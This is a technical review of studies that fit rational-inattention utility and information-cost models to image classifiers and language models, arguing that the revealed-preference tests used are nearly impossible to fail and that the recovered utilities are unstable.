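Pattanayak and colleagues tested five architectures: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network. They trained each one with three schedules for the step size, which controls how much each training update changes the network. The step size started at 0.01 and halved every 20, 30 or 40 epochs, depending on the schedule. For each of the 15 combinations of architecture and schedule, they trained 20 networks, the first for 10 epochs, the second for 20 and so on up to 200, and treated each network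 as a separate decision maker.

In the shared-utility model, a network that has trained for longer is less sensitive to the information cost. The separate-utility model lets the utility change between 10 and 20 epochs even though the training loss stays the same, so it is a less natural description of one design at different stages of training.

The decision data are averaged softmax scores, so a network that becomes more confident between 100 and 200 epochs counts as having changed its decisions even if it predicts the same labels.

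### How to read the margins

Every group passed both tests. To measure how comfortably, Pattanayak and colleagues computed the largest margin ε by which all the inequalities could hold, divided by the sum of the squared utilities (averaged over the networks in the separate-utility model). The table gives the range across the three schedules, in ten-thousandths:

| Architecture | Separate utilities | One shared utility |
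|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 30–38 | 4.7–5.1 |
| AlexNet | 32–41 | 3.2–4.6 |
| VGG16 | 96–120 | 4.0–4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 126–132 | 2.8–3.8 |
| Network-in-Network | 108–149 | 3.4–5.6 |

The paper's text assigns some of these figures to the wrong architectures. It reports an average of 122 for LeNet and AlexNet and 35 for the other three, but the published table shows the reverse.

Pattanayak and colleagues call these margins large, but the measure depends on the scale of the utilities. As noted earlier, halving all the utilities and costs doubles it. Dividing LeNet's utilities and costs by four would raise its average from about 34 to 138, above that of any other architecture, and the new utilities would rationalise the same decisions. Dividing the margin by the square root of the sum of squares would remove this dependence on scale.

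The scale problem also affects the comparison between the two models. The average margin is about 21 times as large with separate utilities as with a shared one, and Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that the separate-utility model fits much better. But a model with more unknowns inevitably has some advantage, and we can't tell how much of the factor of 21 comes from the extra unknowns and how much from the scale of the utilities.

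Even with a fixed scale, a small margin does not necessarily mean a poor fit. If a group contains two identical networks, the NIAC comparisons can hold by a margin ε only if each network's information costs at least ε more than the other's, which is impossible unless ε is zero. Twenty copies of a perfect classifier would therefore have a margin of zero. Pattanayak and colleagues note that a group of networks that guess at random also has a margin of zero, and they interpret the margin as a measure of how informative the networks are. The margin also measures how much the networks differ, and the two most similar networks limit it for the whole group.

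This could explain why, for all five architectures, the separate-utility margin is smallest when the step size halves every 20 epochs and largest when it halves every 40. If the order were random, the chance of seeing this order in all five would be 1 in 7,776. By the last few epochs, the step size has fallen to about 1/500 of its starting value with the fastest schedule but only to 1/16 with the slowest. Networks trained for 180 and 200 epochs are therefore likely to be more alike with the fastest schedule, which would reduce the margin.

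The shared-utility model is harder to satisfy when networks are similar. If network k's information costs at least as much as network j's, it must also be worth at least ε more under the shared utility. The values of the 20 networks' information must therefore be at least ε apart and span at least 19ε. If every correct label is worth 1, the value equals the accuracy. If accuracy then rises from 70% to 90% during training, ε can't exceed 0.2/19, or about 0.01. A larger group of networks would lower this limit, even if the model described them equally well.

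### Trucks and ships

The journal version also reports the sparsest shared utility function for each architecture and schedule. All errors have a utility of zero, so each utility function consists of ten numbers, one for correctly labelling each class. For VGG16 with the 20-epoch schedule, a correct "truck" has a utility of 170.69 and a correct "ship" 1.43. Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that this network prioritises classifying trucks correctly about 100 times as much as ships (the ratio of the two utilities is about 119).

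The other two schedules reverse the order. With the 30-epoch schedule, a truck is worth 11.90 and a ship 145.99, and with the 40-epoch schedule, a truck is worth 17.09 and a ship 20.28. The table shows how many times as much a correct "truck" is worth as a correct "ship" in all 15 results:

| Architecture | Halved every 20 epochs | Every 30 epochs | Every 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
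| AlexNet | 2.1 | 0.47 | 32 |
| VGG16 | 119 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| Network-in-Network | 1.3 | 0.06 | 2.7 |

Trucks are worth more than ships in seven results and less in eight, though in one of those eight the difference is only 2.47 to 2.48. No architecture has the same order with all three schedules.

The utilities of the other classes are often just as unstable. In ResNet-50, airplanes have the highest utility with the 20-epoch schedule and the lowest with the 30-epoch one. In AlexNet, ships go from the highest with the 30-epoch schedule to the lowest with the 40-epoch one. The spread also changes. AlexNet's most valuable class is worth 5 times as much as its least valuable one with the 20-epoch schedule and 534 times as much with the 30-epoch one.

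We can compare the full orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and close to 0, on average, when they are unrelated. Its average over the three pairs of schedules is −0.33 for VGG16, −0.16 for ResNet-50, −0.11 for Network-in-Network and 0.12 for AlexNet. For these four architectures, the order of the classes with one schedule is almost no help in predicting the order with another.

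LeNet is the exception, with correlations of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.83, an average of 0.71. Two unrelated orderings of ten classes would reach 0.65 only about once in 40 times. With every schedule, dogs, frogs and horses are in the top half of LeNet's ordering, and cars, ships and trucks are in the bottom half. LeNet is the oldest and simplest of the five designs and probably makes the most errors. Because errors limit the utilities, its feasible set may be smaller, leaving the selection rule less freedom. If so, the stable ordering reflects which mistakes LeNet makes, and other utilities in the set could still order the classes differently.

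For the other architectures, the sparsity rule could cause the instability by itself. As shown earlier, it favours extreme utilities and can have several equally good solutions. Under NIAS, a truck can be worth 119 times as much as a ship if ships outnumber trucks by at least 119 to 1 among the images labelled "ship", and a ship can be worth 12 times as much as a truck if trucks outnumber ships by at least 12 to 1 among the images labelled "truck". These conditions concern different groups of images, so a single network can satisfy both. The two VGG16 utilities could therefore rationalise the same labels, in which case the change of schedule only moved the solver from one to the other.

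Alternatively, the schedule, or random differences between training runs, may really have changed how the networks treat trucks and ships. The published table contains only one utility for each combination, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. One could check by running the solver from several starting points on the same confusion matrices and by retraining the networks with the same schedule. Without such checks, "VGG16 prioritises trucks" describes one solution to an optimisation problem, not an established property of VGG16.

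Pattanayak and colleagues estimate sets of utilities because every utility in the feasible set explains the decisions equally well. This is a strong argument against reading more into the sparsest one. It may be a convenient representative of the set for a figure or summary, but that is no reason to prefer its order of the classes to the order in any other utility in the set.

The stated method fixes the L2 norm of the utilities at 1, but the ten published values for VGG16 with the 20-epoch schedule have a norm of about 319, so they must be on a different scale. That scale may differ from row to row, so we should compare only the ratios within a row. The paper also gives the priority of labelling a cat as a cat rather than as a dog as an example of what utilities can show, but the published utilities are zero for every error, so they can't show which mistakes are worse.

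### Which architecture has the highest information cost?

Pattanayak and colleagues also compare the information costs that accompany the sparsest utilities. They conclude that the cost of learning accurate image features is highest for AlexNet and lowest for ResNet-50.

The shared-utility model doesn't support this comparison, because costs enter it only as the product λ_k × C, where λ_k is network k's sensitivity to cost. Multiplying all of ResNet-50's costs by 100 and dividing its sensitivities by 100 leaves every inequality unchanged, but might make ResNet-50 appear to have the highest costs. The solver fits each architecture separately, so their costs have no common scale. The order of the costs within one architecture is more meaningful, once we have chosen a utility.

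The argument that the model needs some information cost is stronger. If all 20 networks had the same utility and information had no cost, they would all choose the most valuable information available, and there would be no reason for a network trained for 10 epochs to perform worse than one trained for 200. In the model, the information cost accounts for that difference, whereas a computer scientist would say that the training hadn't finished.

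### Predicting accuracy on noisy images

The third result is a prediction, which could in principle make the utilities useful in practice. Pattanayak and colleagues added random noise to the training images and trained networks at 11 noise levels, with variances from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. They fitted the separate-utility model to these networks by maximum margin. They then predicted how well networks would classify each class at the ten midpoints, 1.05 to 1.95, and trained networks at those levels to check.

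To predict accuracies at a variance of 1.45, for example, the analyst averages the utilities of the networks trained at 1.4 and 1.5. A computer then searches for the confusion matrix that maximises expected utility minus the fitted information cost, using the averaged utilities. The matrix's entries for correct labels are the predicted accuracies.

Averaged over the ten midpoints, the error for any one class and architecture was between 1.5 and 5.9 percentage points. Averaged over classes as well, it was 2.7 points for ResNet-50, 3.6 for AlexNet, 3.9 for LeNet, 4.1 for VGG16 and 4.2 for Network-in-Network. The paper gives 3.5 for Network-in-Network, which doesn't match its own table. Pattanayak and colleagues describe these results as an accuracy exceeding 94%, which is 100 minus the 5.9-point error. Errors at individual midpoints may have been larger.

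A simpler method would be to average the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels, without using utilities. Pattanayak and colleagues don't report trying it. The only alternative they discuss is interpolating the networks' hundreds of thousands of weights, which they dismiss as intractable.

The missing comparison matters because accuracy probably changes little between neighbouring noise levels. If it falls steadily as the noise increases, averaging the neighbours would give the correct answer, and copying the accuracy from one neighbour would be off by only half a step. For copying to be off by 4 points, accuracy would have to fall by 8 points per step, or 80 points over the whole range. Random differences between training runs would make both methods less accurate, but they would affect the utility-based predictions too. So an error of about 4 points could be worse than the simplest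 forecast would give.

There is also a problem with the prediction itself, which we can see with Networks A and B. In the earlier example, a miss did 0.80 units of harm for Network A and 0.95 for Network B, a false alarm did 0.20 and 0.05, and each network's information cost 20. Suppose we want to predict the confusion matrix of a network halfway between them, with harms of 0.875 and 0.125. With the cost formula given earlier, these two are equally good:

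| | Harm | Information cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses, 105 false alarms | 13.1 | 33 | 46.1 |
| 30 misses, 135 false alarms | 43.1 | 3 | 46.1 |

No confusion matrix has a lower total than these two, and every mixture of them has the same total. Under the model, the new network could therefore detect anywhere from 70% to 100% of sick patients. This prediction is less precise than assuming that the new network will fall between networks A and B, which detect 80% and 95%.

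The ties occur because the formula's penalty is only just large enough to stop the observed networks from switching, which leaves many alternatives exactly as good as the observed choices. Adding networks removes some of these ties but not all. With ten classes, a confusion matrix has 90 free entries, and comparing 11 utilities restricts at most ten combinations of them. The published predictions must therefore depend partly on which of many optimal answers the solver returned. For example, a solver that starts its search at a neighbouring network's confusion matrix could produce accurate predictions whatever the utilities were.

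### More classes and a newer architecture

The journal version adds two experiments with a vision transformer, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Pattanayak and colleagues took a transformer already trained on a larger collection of images and trained it further to recognise 80 classes. In one experiment they used images from Tiny ImageNet and varied the noise in the training images over five levels. In the other they used CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and recorded the confusion matrix after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 epochs.

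Both groups of five networks passed, with margins of 0.01 and 0.02. These are numerically larger than LeNet's margin of about 0.003, but they have the same scale problem and come from a much easier test. Five networks require only 20 NIAC comparisons, compared with 380 for 20 networks, and a small group is less likely to contain two networks that are nearly the same.

With 80 classes, each network's utility function has 6,400 entries. To make the calculation feasible, Pattanayak and colleagues set the utility of every error to zero, leaving 80. They also computed a maximum-margin solution for 25 classes without this restriction, with 625 utilities for each of the five networks. These experiments show the method can handle more classes and a different architecture. They don't test whether retraining the networks changes the utilities, which is the main doubt about the CIFAR-10 results.

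### Language models as decision makers

Jain and Krishnamurthy applied the same framework to large language models. Their experiments used the open-source models LLaMA and Mistral, as well as ChatGPT, mainly to detect hate speech and assess product quality. They conclude that an individual language-model agent meets the conditions for a rationally inattentive decision maker.

The conclusion covers two kinds of agent and is less surprising for the kind that Jain and Krishnamurthy built by connecting a language model to a separate program. The language model turns the text into a few simple measurements. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the true state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. We should expect such an agent to satisfy NIAS, because its designers programmed it to maximise a utility they chose. Testing it is still a useful check on the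 method, since we can compare the chosen utility with the set of utilities that the method recovers.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also estimated the utility of an off-the-shelf language model that labels hate speech without this extra program. Nobody has built a utility into this model, so the test is more likely to show something new. But it has the same difficulties as the tests on image classifiers, because they also select single utilities from the feasible set. If a selected utility placed a high value on catching the most hateful posts, we would need to know whether the other utilities in the feasible set did too before treating this as a finding about the language model.

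It is also difficult to find several decision makers that share an information cost. With image classifiers, researchers can train the same architecture for different lengths of time. Someone who has only an off-the-shelf language model can't retrain it, but could change its instructions. A moderator might ask it to flag only clear cases of hate speech, and then to flag anything doubtful. Researchers could treat the language model under each instruction as a separate decision maker, with different utilities but the same information cost. This assumption seems reasonable if the instructions change only how cautious the labels are. It is harder to defend if one of them also includes examples of hate speech, because the examples might help the language model interpret the posts better at no extra information cost.

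Language models can avoid the problem with averaged scores because they often sample their answers with probabilities given by their scores. Averaging the scores then gives the correct confusion matrix.

The tests are also harder to interpret when agents see each other's decisions. Jain and Krishnamurthy show that when language-model agents judge the same question one after another and learn from earlier answers, they eventually all make the same decision, which economists call herding. A late agent may ignore the text in front of it and copy the others. Its confusion matrix could still look good if the first few agents read their texts carefully. An analyst who used that matrix to infer the late agent's information cost would be measuring information that other agents had acquired.

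### Attention in language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy write that self-attention, a part of most language models, partly inspired their models. When a language model processes a word, self-attention scores each word in the text for relevance, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the information about those words. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

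There is some mathematical similarity to rational inattention. The softmax weights are the ones that maximise

sum over words i of (w_i × s_i) − sum over words i of (w_i × ln w_i)

where s_i is the score of word i and w_i is its weight. The first sum rewards putting weight on relevant words and the second rewards spreading it out. In rational inattention with a mutual-information cost, the probabilities of different actions also depend exponentially on their payoffs, for a similar reason.

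But self-attention differs from rational inattention. A rationally inattentive agent chooses how much to learn about the true state and incurs a larger penalty the more it learns. Self-attention combines information from words already in the language model's input, and a standard version does the same amount of computation whether it puts nearly all the weight on one word or spreads it evenly. Nothing in the attention weights corresponds to the agent's penalty for learning more.

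The revealed preference tests don't use attention weights, so two language models with the same confusion matrices would get the same result even if their attention weights were different. LeNet and the other four CIFAR-10 architectures also passed, though they have no self-attention. A pass therefore isn't evidence that self-attention works like rational inattention, and we can't use the utilities inferred from a language model's labels to work out which words it attended to.

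## What passing the test shows

All the groups of image classifiers described above passed, whether each network had its own utility or all of them shared one. How much we learn from a pass depends on which confusion matrices would have failed, and in the separate-utility model none would have. A constant utility for every network, with equal costs, satisfies all the inequalities. Excluding constant utilities doesn't make the test any harder to pass, because other utilities always satisfy the inequalities too, usually with some margin. The proof is original to this report.

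### A utility that fits any network

For network k, let

u_k(x, a) = L × ln[ p_k(x | a) / p(x) ]

where p(x) is the prior and L is any positive number. Giving label a to an item of class x then has positive utility if x is more common in the group labelled a than in the whole test set. Let the network's information cost be the average utility of its own labels:

c_k = L × sum over x and a of p_k(x, a) × ln[ p_k(x | a) / p(x) ]

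This is L times the mutual information between class and label.

We also need a measure of how far one mix of classes, m, is from another, q. The divergence is

D(m, q) = sum over x of m(x) × ln[ m(x) / q(x) ]

D(m, q) is zero when the two mixes are the same and positive otherwise. This follows because ln z is never more than z − 1. Applying this to each term gives −D(m, q) ≤ sum over x of m(x) × [q(x)/m(x) − 1] = 1 − 1 = 0.

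For NIAS, write p_k(· | a) for the whole revealed posterior of label a. When we subtract one utility from another, the prior cancels:

sum over x of p_k(x | a) × [u_k(x, b) − u_k(x, a)] = −L × D( p_k(· | a), p_k(· | b) ) ≤ 0

For NIAC, network k's own information is worth exactly c_k, so its payoff after the cost is zero. Suppose it takes network j's information instead, and gives label b to the group that network j labelled a. The average utility in that group is L × sum over x of p_j(x | a) × ln[p_k(x | b)/p(x)]. The group's contribution to c_j, per item, is L × sum over x of p_j(x | a) × ln[p_j(x | a)/p(x)]. The prior cancels again, and the difference is −L × D( p_j(· | a), p_k(· | b) ). With the best new label for every group,

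V(k, j) − c_j = −L × sum over a of p_j(a) × [ smallest D( p_j(· | a), p_k(· | b) ) over labels b ] ≤ 0

where p_j(a) is the share of items that network j labelled a. No network can gain by switching, whatever the data.

The construction works because it treats each label as a forecast of the mix of classes and scores that forecast with cross-entropy. The best forecast for any group is its actual mix, which is the forecast we attached to its label.

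With L = 1, the formulas give these values for Networks A and B:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 1.55 | 0.96 |
| Sick, cleared | −1.42 | −2.54 |
| Healthy, flagged | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Healthy, cleared | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Information cost | 0.113 | 0.087 |

Each network's payoff is zero with its own information. With the other's information it would be −0.039 for Network A and −0.026 for Network B.

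Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also require utilities between 0 and 1 and positive costs. Choosing a small L and adding 0.5 to every utility meets the first requirement, and adding the same positive number to every cost meets the second.

The formula breaks down if a cell of the confusion matrix is empty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Averaged softmax scores never produce empty cells, but counted labels can. In that case we can score the forecasts by squared error:

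u_k(x, a) = L × [ 2 × p_k(x | a) − sum over x′ of p_k(x′ | a)² ]

with c_k again equal to the average utility of the network's own labels. The same steps work, with squared distances in place of divergences, so even a perfect classifier passes. A label that a network never uses can have a utility low enough to make it a bad choice everywhere.

### What a pass leaves open

Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in the ten-class network that labels 90% of each class correctly makes it call 90% of cats dogs and 90% of dogs cats. The formula then gives a utility of 2.2 for labelling a cat "dog" and −2.2 for labelling it "cat", and the network passes with the same margin as before. In the inequalities, labels are only names for groups of images, so reshuffling them does not change the result. Twenty confusion matrices filled with random numbers would also pass.

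Free utilities can also hide the difficulty of a task. Suppose that 8% of the images labelled "cat" are dogs and 0.25% are horses. With L = 1, the formula gives a utility of −0.22 for calling a dog a cat and −3.7 for calling a horse a cat. Dogs and cats may simply look alike in small photographs, but an analyst might conclude from these utilities that the network treats calling a dog a cat as a minor error.

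Testing more networks need not make the test non-trivial in the separate-utility model, because each new network comes with a new utility. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's comparison with fitting a line suggests otherwise. In their analogy, the slope is the utility and the intercept is the information cost. But with separate utilities, each point gets a line with its own slope, and the lines need only share an intercept. Such lines can always be drawn if no point lies on the vertical axis.

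The margin depends on how informative the labels are and how much the networks differ because, in the proof, the inequalities hold by L times the divergences between revealed posteriors. No perturbation can make the data fail the separate-utility test, since if a change breaks the inequalities for one set of utilities, another set will satisfy them. The margin in this test is therefore not the smallest perturbation that would make the data fail, although Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also describe it that way.

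### Any cost function fits as well

The costs in the proof have the form that economists use most, the Shannon cost. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, write it in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(m) = −sum over x of m(x) × ln m(x)

cost = κ × [ H(prior) − sum over a of p(a) × H( p(· | a) ) ]

The bracket is the average fall in entropy from the prior to the revealed posteriors, which is another way to write mutual information, and κ is the price per unit. They also give a condition for labels to be optimal under this cost. For every class x and any two labels a and b in use,

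p(x | a) / exp[ u(x, a)/κ ] = p(x | b) / exp[ u(x, b)/κ ]

A further inequality ensures that the decision maker has no reason to use the remaining labels. If we insert the utility from the proof and set κ = L, both sides equal the prior p(x), so the inequality holds. Each network's choice is therefore the best one available, not just better than the other networks' choices. An analyst who committed to the Shannon cost in advance could still explain any confusion matrix without empty cells. In a revision of the same paper, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) note that under the Shannon cost, every posterior is optimal in some decision problem.

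Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that this is not a peculiarity of the Shannon cost. They suppose that an analyst knows a decision maker's cost function exactly but knows nothing about the utility, and sees choices from a single menu, meaning one fixed set of available actions. Their conditions on the cost function are mild:

- More information never costs less.
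- Mixing two information strategies costs no more than the average of their costs (convexity).
- If a sequence of strategies approaches a limit, the limit doesn't cost more than the strategies leading up to it (lower semicontinuity).
- At least one strategy has a finite cost.

Under these conditions, every pattern of decisions with a finite cost is arbitrarily close to one that is optimal for some utility. With a finite number of classes, as in classification, every pattern in the interior of the finite-cost set is itself optimal for some utility. If all patterns have finite costs, this interior consists of the confusion matrices without empty cells.

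Only patterns on the edge can be impossible to rationalise. Under the Shannon cost, for example, a perfect classifier is never optimal, because the marginal cost of information grows without limit as the classifier approaches certainty about a class. But a classifier that makes each kind of error once in a billion images can be optimal, and no realistic test set would distinguish the two. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that learning costs alone yield no predictions that finite data could falsify, apart from ruling out patterns that the decision maker cannot achieve.

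Some utilities explain a classifier's decisions only by making the decision maker indifferent. If information is free, for example, only a utility that makes all labels equally good can explain a confusion matrix without empty cells. To show that the result does not rely on such utilities, Lipnowski and Ravid prove a stronger version, in which some utility makes the observed pattern, or one arbitrarily close to it, the only optimal one. This version needs three further conditions: strictly more information always costs strictly more, there are at least as many classes as labels, and the set of finite-cost patterns is not confined to a thin slice of all possible patterns. The Shannon cost meets all three for a classifier with one label per class.

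Their theorem concerns one decision maker, but in the separate-utility model we can apply it to each network using the same cost function. Any cost function that meets the four conditions and gives every pattern a finite cost can therefore rationalise any group of networks without empty cells. This means we can't tell from the decision data whether the networks' information cost has the Shannon form, a quadratic form or some other form.

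### One utility for all the networks

In the shared-utility model, all networks have the same utility u and differ only in their sensitivity to cost, λ_k. Some data can now fail the test, but only by violating NIAS. The following argument, also derived in this report, shows that the cost inequalities always have a solution.

Suppose u satisfies NIAS for every network, and let V(k) be the value of network k's information. Choose any increasing function f that curves upwards, such as f(v) = e^v, and set

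c_k = f(V(k)) and λ_k = 1 / f′(V(k))

where f′ is the slope of f. A curve that bends upwards never falls below any of its tangents, so for every pair of networks

f(V(j)) ≥ f(V(k)) + f′(V(k)) × [V(j) − V(k)]

Multiplying by λ_k and rearranging gives V(k) − λ_k c_k ≥ V(j) − λ_k c_j, which is the cost inequality for the shared-utility model.

For example, suppose a miss does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Network A then does an average of 0.29 units of harm per X-ray, and Network B does 0.32. With f(v) = e^v, the costs are 0.748 and 0.726, so Network A's information costs 3% more. With f(v) = e^(10v), it costs 35% more. Both functions fit the confusion matrices equally well. Only the order of the costs is fixed, with more valuable information costing more. If every correct label is worth 1 and every error 0, the costs rank the networks by accuracy, a ranking we could have calculated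 without the model.

NIAS remains as the only real test, and a competent classifier will usually pass it. With the same simple utility, NIAS becomes

p_k(b | a) − p_k(a | a) ≤ 0

This means no other class may be more common than cats among the images labelled "cat", and the same holds for every other label. A network that breaks this rule can still pass with another utility, as Network A does. Most of the X-rays it flags are healthy, but its labels are optimal if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm.

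Averaging the softmax scores makes failure even less likely. When classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the rule requires only that cats have a higher average "cat" score than the images of any other class. For example, a two-class network could give every cat scores of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", and every dog scores of 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". Its averaged scores would pass even though it labels every image "dog".

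Networks fail the shared-utility test only if they use the labels in conflicting ways. Suppose we pool Network A with a copy of itself that has the labels swapped. Network A flags a group of 80 sick and 90 healthy patients, and the copy clears the same group. A shared utility must make flagging and clearing equally good on average for these patients, and also for the other 830. With two classes, that is possible only if the utility doesn't depend on the label. Once we exclude such utilities, the pair fails the shared-utility test, but it still passes the separate-utility test.

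With ten classes, the test requires one utility that can sort all the networks' revealed posteriors by label. Each posterior can be treated as a point, with one coordinate for the share of each class. Flat boundaries must be able to separate the points for every pair of labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Twenty networks that share a design and have learned the same ten classes are likely to have their "cat" points close together, so failure would have been surprising.

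### What would give the test content

Lipnowski and Ravid point out that studies of information costs typically assume that the analyst knows the utility, either directly or from decisions in which learning plays no role. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) presents a test designed to characterise every pattern of mistakes that costly learning could explain. When the payoffs are known, the test excludes many patterns. In the earlier example, a person was more careful where less was at stake, and her choices failed NIAC. They would have passed if we had allowed each problem to have its own unknown utility. For a classifier, the analyst may be able to learn the utility from the training loss.

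Partial knowledge of the utility function can be enough to reject a cost function. Suppose we know only that every case of pneumonia is equally valuable to detect, and that 50 of the 100 sick patients have obvious signs and 50 have faint ones. Caplin and colleagues show that a decision maker with a Shannon cost treats classes with the same payoffs identically, so a network with this cost should detect the same share of both groups. If Network A's 80 detections consisted of 48 obvious cases and 32 faint ones, we could reject the Shannon cost. A cost function that made faint signs harder to learn about might still fit.

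Fixing the cost function can also rule out a shared utility. As shown earlier, the data from Networks A and B fit either a Shannon cost or a shared utility, but not both together.

Another option is to change the menu of available labels. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, for smooth cost functions with a few further properties, a decision maker's choices from a full set of actions often determine her choices when some actions are removed. Their example has three equally common states and three actions, which we can think of as classes and labels X, Y and Z. With all three labels available, 1/5 of the items in class 1 receive X and 2/5 receive Y. With only X and Y available, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. In class 1, Y is twice as common as X both times, as the Shannon cost requires when all the available labels are equally common overall. If the two-label shares had been 1/4 and 3/4, with the reverse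 for class 2, no utility could have made both menus fit the Shannon cost.

The same example rules out a cost equal to mutual information raised to a power greater than 1, because the decision maker acquires different amounts of information under the two menus. One menu alone could not have distinguished these cost functions. A researcher could vary a language model's menu by changing the list of labels in its instructions. An image classifier would need retraining for each list, because deleting a label from a trained network does not change what the network has learned.

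### A summary or a forecast

A defender of the method could reply that a model may be useful even if no data could refute it. It might summarise a network's behaviour or predict how the network will behave in new conditions. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy claim that their model does both, and describe it as a parsimonious replacement for millions of network parameters.

The separate-utility model is no more compact than the data it summarises. Twenty ten-class confusion matrices contain 1,800 free numbers, 90 for each network, while the model has 2,020 unknowns. Even after we discount the freedom to change utilities and costs without affecting any of the inequalities, 1,818 unknowns remain.

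The shared-utility model has only 140 unknowns, but it loses most of the detail in a confusion matrix. Its cost formula depends on the matrix only through the value of the information under u, so any two matrices with the same value are equally good choices for a network. If all correct labels are worth the same, the model can represent a network's 85% accuracy, but not whether the network confuses cats with dogs or with ships.

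Prediction is a better defence, because a forecast can be wrong even when the model behind it fits all past data. The forecasts for noisy images could have failed in this way, but without a comparison with simple averaging, we can't tell whether the utilities contributed to them. A more demanding test would be to fix a cost function in advance and use it to make a forecast in a situation where simpler methods predict something different.

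Suppose Network A has a Shannon cost, and a hospital retrains it on patients of whom 30% are sick instead of 10%, without changing the harms or κ. The optimality condition for labels in use doesn't contain the prior, so the revealed posteriors should stay at 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for the rest. The network would have to flag 62% of all patients for the two groups to average 30% sick. It would then detect 97% of the sick, up from 80%, and flag 47% of the healthy, up from 10%. The alternative forecast is that retraining leaves both rates unchanged. A test set of a few hundred patients would be enough to tell which forecast was closer.

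## Tests in which the training objective is known

When every network has its own unknown utilities, any group of classifiers passes the revealed preference tests. A group can fail once we know the utilities, and the training loss, which the network's designer knows, is one natural candidate for them. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin and colleagues train the same network with several class weights and treat each weighted loss, with its sign reversed, as that network's utilities. They then test whether what the networks learn changes with the weights as an economic model predicts.

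### A capacity limit or a cost of learning

One model assumes a capacity limit. Each network uses the way of learning that is best for its own objective, from a fixed set that depends on the architecture and the training images but not on the class weight. Caplin and colleagues think this matches the intuitive picture of machine learning, in which training searches a fixed set of mathematical operations for the one with the lowest loss. In the other model, costly learning, a network may not acquire better information because its cost is too high, and only NIAC has to hold.

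Let V(k, j) again be the value of network j's information to network k. The capacity limit requires

V(k, k) ≥ V(k, j) for every pair of networks k and j

Network j chose its information from the fixed set, so network k could have chosen it too. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every pair, we can let the fixed set be the information we observed, and each network's choice is then the best one in it. Caplin and colleagues prove this in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* and call the condition "no improving switches". Adding up the inequalities around a cycle gives NIAC, so any data that fit a capacity limit also fit costly learning, with the same cost for every network's information.

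Both models fit networks A and B. Under the harms we first used to compare them, neither network would do better with the other's information. The range of possible cost differences between them includes zero, so we don't need a difference in cost to explain their choices.

Now suppose that for Network B a miss does 0.90 units of harm and a false alarm 0.10. Network B's own information then leads to 31.5 units of harm, while Network A's would lead to only 27, so a capacity limit cannot explain these data. NIAC still holds, because swapping the networks' information would reduce Network B's harm by 4.5 units but, as before, increase Network A's by 24. Costly learning can explain the data if Network A's information costs between 4.5 and 24 units more than Network B's.

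People often fail the capacity test. In the ball-counting experiment, they were more accurate when a right answer earned more. If their capacity had been fixed, they could have been just as accurate at the low stakes. Caplin and colleagues reject the capacity limit for this experiment and for others in which people identified shapes or counted balls. They find no clear violation when people judged angles, and suggest that extra effort may not help much with such a task.

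### The value of information under a weighted loss

In these tests the network's action is its score, so we need the value of information for scores instead of labels. Take a group of X-rays, n_s of them from sick patients and n_h from healthy ones, and suppose the loss has a weight of β on sick patients and 1 − β on healthy ones. By the earlier formula for class weights, the best single score for the group is

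s = β n_s / [β n_s + (1 − β) n_h]

and the group's loss is then −β n_s × ln(s) − (1 − β) n_h × ln(1 − s). Adding up the groups gives the lowest loss that the information allows. If we treat the flagged and cleared X-rays of Networks A and B as the groups, the totals are:

| Loss over 1,000 X-rays | With A's information | With B's information |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (β = 0.5) | 105.9 | 119.2 |
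| 99 to 1 (β = 0.99) | 21.7 | 20.0 |

A capacity limit could explain these networks if the designer had trained Network A with equal weights and Network B with 99-to-1 weights. If the designer had done the reverse, each network would have had a lower loss with the other's information, and neither model could have explained the data.

### Three weights for one pneumonia network

Caplin and colleagues applied both tests to the 121-layer pneumonia network and the 112,120 chest X-rays described earlier. They set the weight β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, so a sick patient counted about 2.3, 9 or 99 times as much as a healthy one. For each weight, they report 400 training runs in the main text and 480 in the appendix, each taking about 90 minutes. By the appendix's count, each X-ray's score is the average over 96 networks not trained on it.

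They had already found that the scores followed the formula for class weights closely. This allowed them to undo the effect of each weight and recover the probability of pneumonia behind each score. They then calculated the best scores for all three loss functions from each set of probabilities. The average losses, in hundredths, were:

| Loss function | Trained with β = 0.7 | Trained with β = 0.9 | Trained with β = 0.99 |
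|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Under a capacity limit, the networks trained with each row's weight should have the lowest loss in that row. This is true only in the first row. Training with β = 0.7 gave the lowest loss on all three loss functions, and training with β = 0.99 gave the highest, even on the β = 0.99 loss function. Caplin and colleagues reject the capacity limit (p = 0.001, corrected for multiple comparisons).

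The departures are small. Switching to the information from β = 0.7 would lower the loss by about 0.1% for β = 0.9 and 0.4% for β = 0.99. The departures are also small compared with the total benefit of learning. Giving every X-ray the same score would lead to losses of at least 3.67 and 1.54, respectively, and the networks' information reduced these by about 0.32 and 0.17. The gain from switching would be roughly 1% of that reduction for β = 0.9 and 3% for β = 0.99.

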